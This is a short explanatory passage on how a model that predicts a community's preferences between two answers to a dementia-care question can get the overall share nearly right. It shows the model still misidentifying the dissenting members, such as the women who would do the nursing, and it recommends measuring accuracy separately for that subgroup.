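Suppose 30% of a community prefers answer B in the dementia case, and a fitted model predicts the choices of members who haven't seen the two answers. It wrongly predicts A for a third of those who prefer B, and B for a tenth of those who prefer A. The predicted share for B is then 20% + 7% = 27%, close to the true 30%. But about a quarter of the people it identifies as preferring B actually prefer A. If most of the B supporters it misses are the sons' wives who would do the nursing, the developer will be wrong about who objects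 even though the total is nearly correct.

The model is right about 83% of the community, so its average accuracy wouldn't reveal poor predictions for the members who disagree most with the others. The developer would have to measure accuracy separately for those members, using real ratings kept out of the training data. Where the predictions are poor, the developer could ask those members directly and use the predictions only for people the model gets right.
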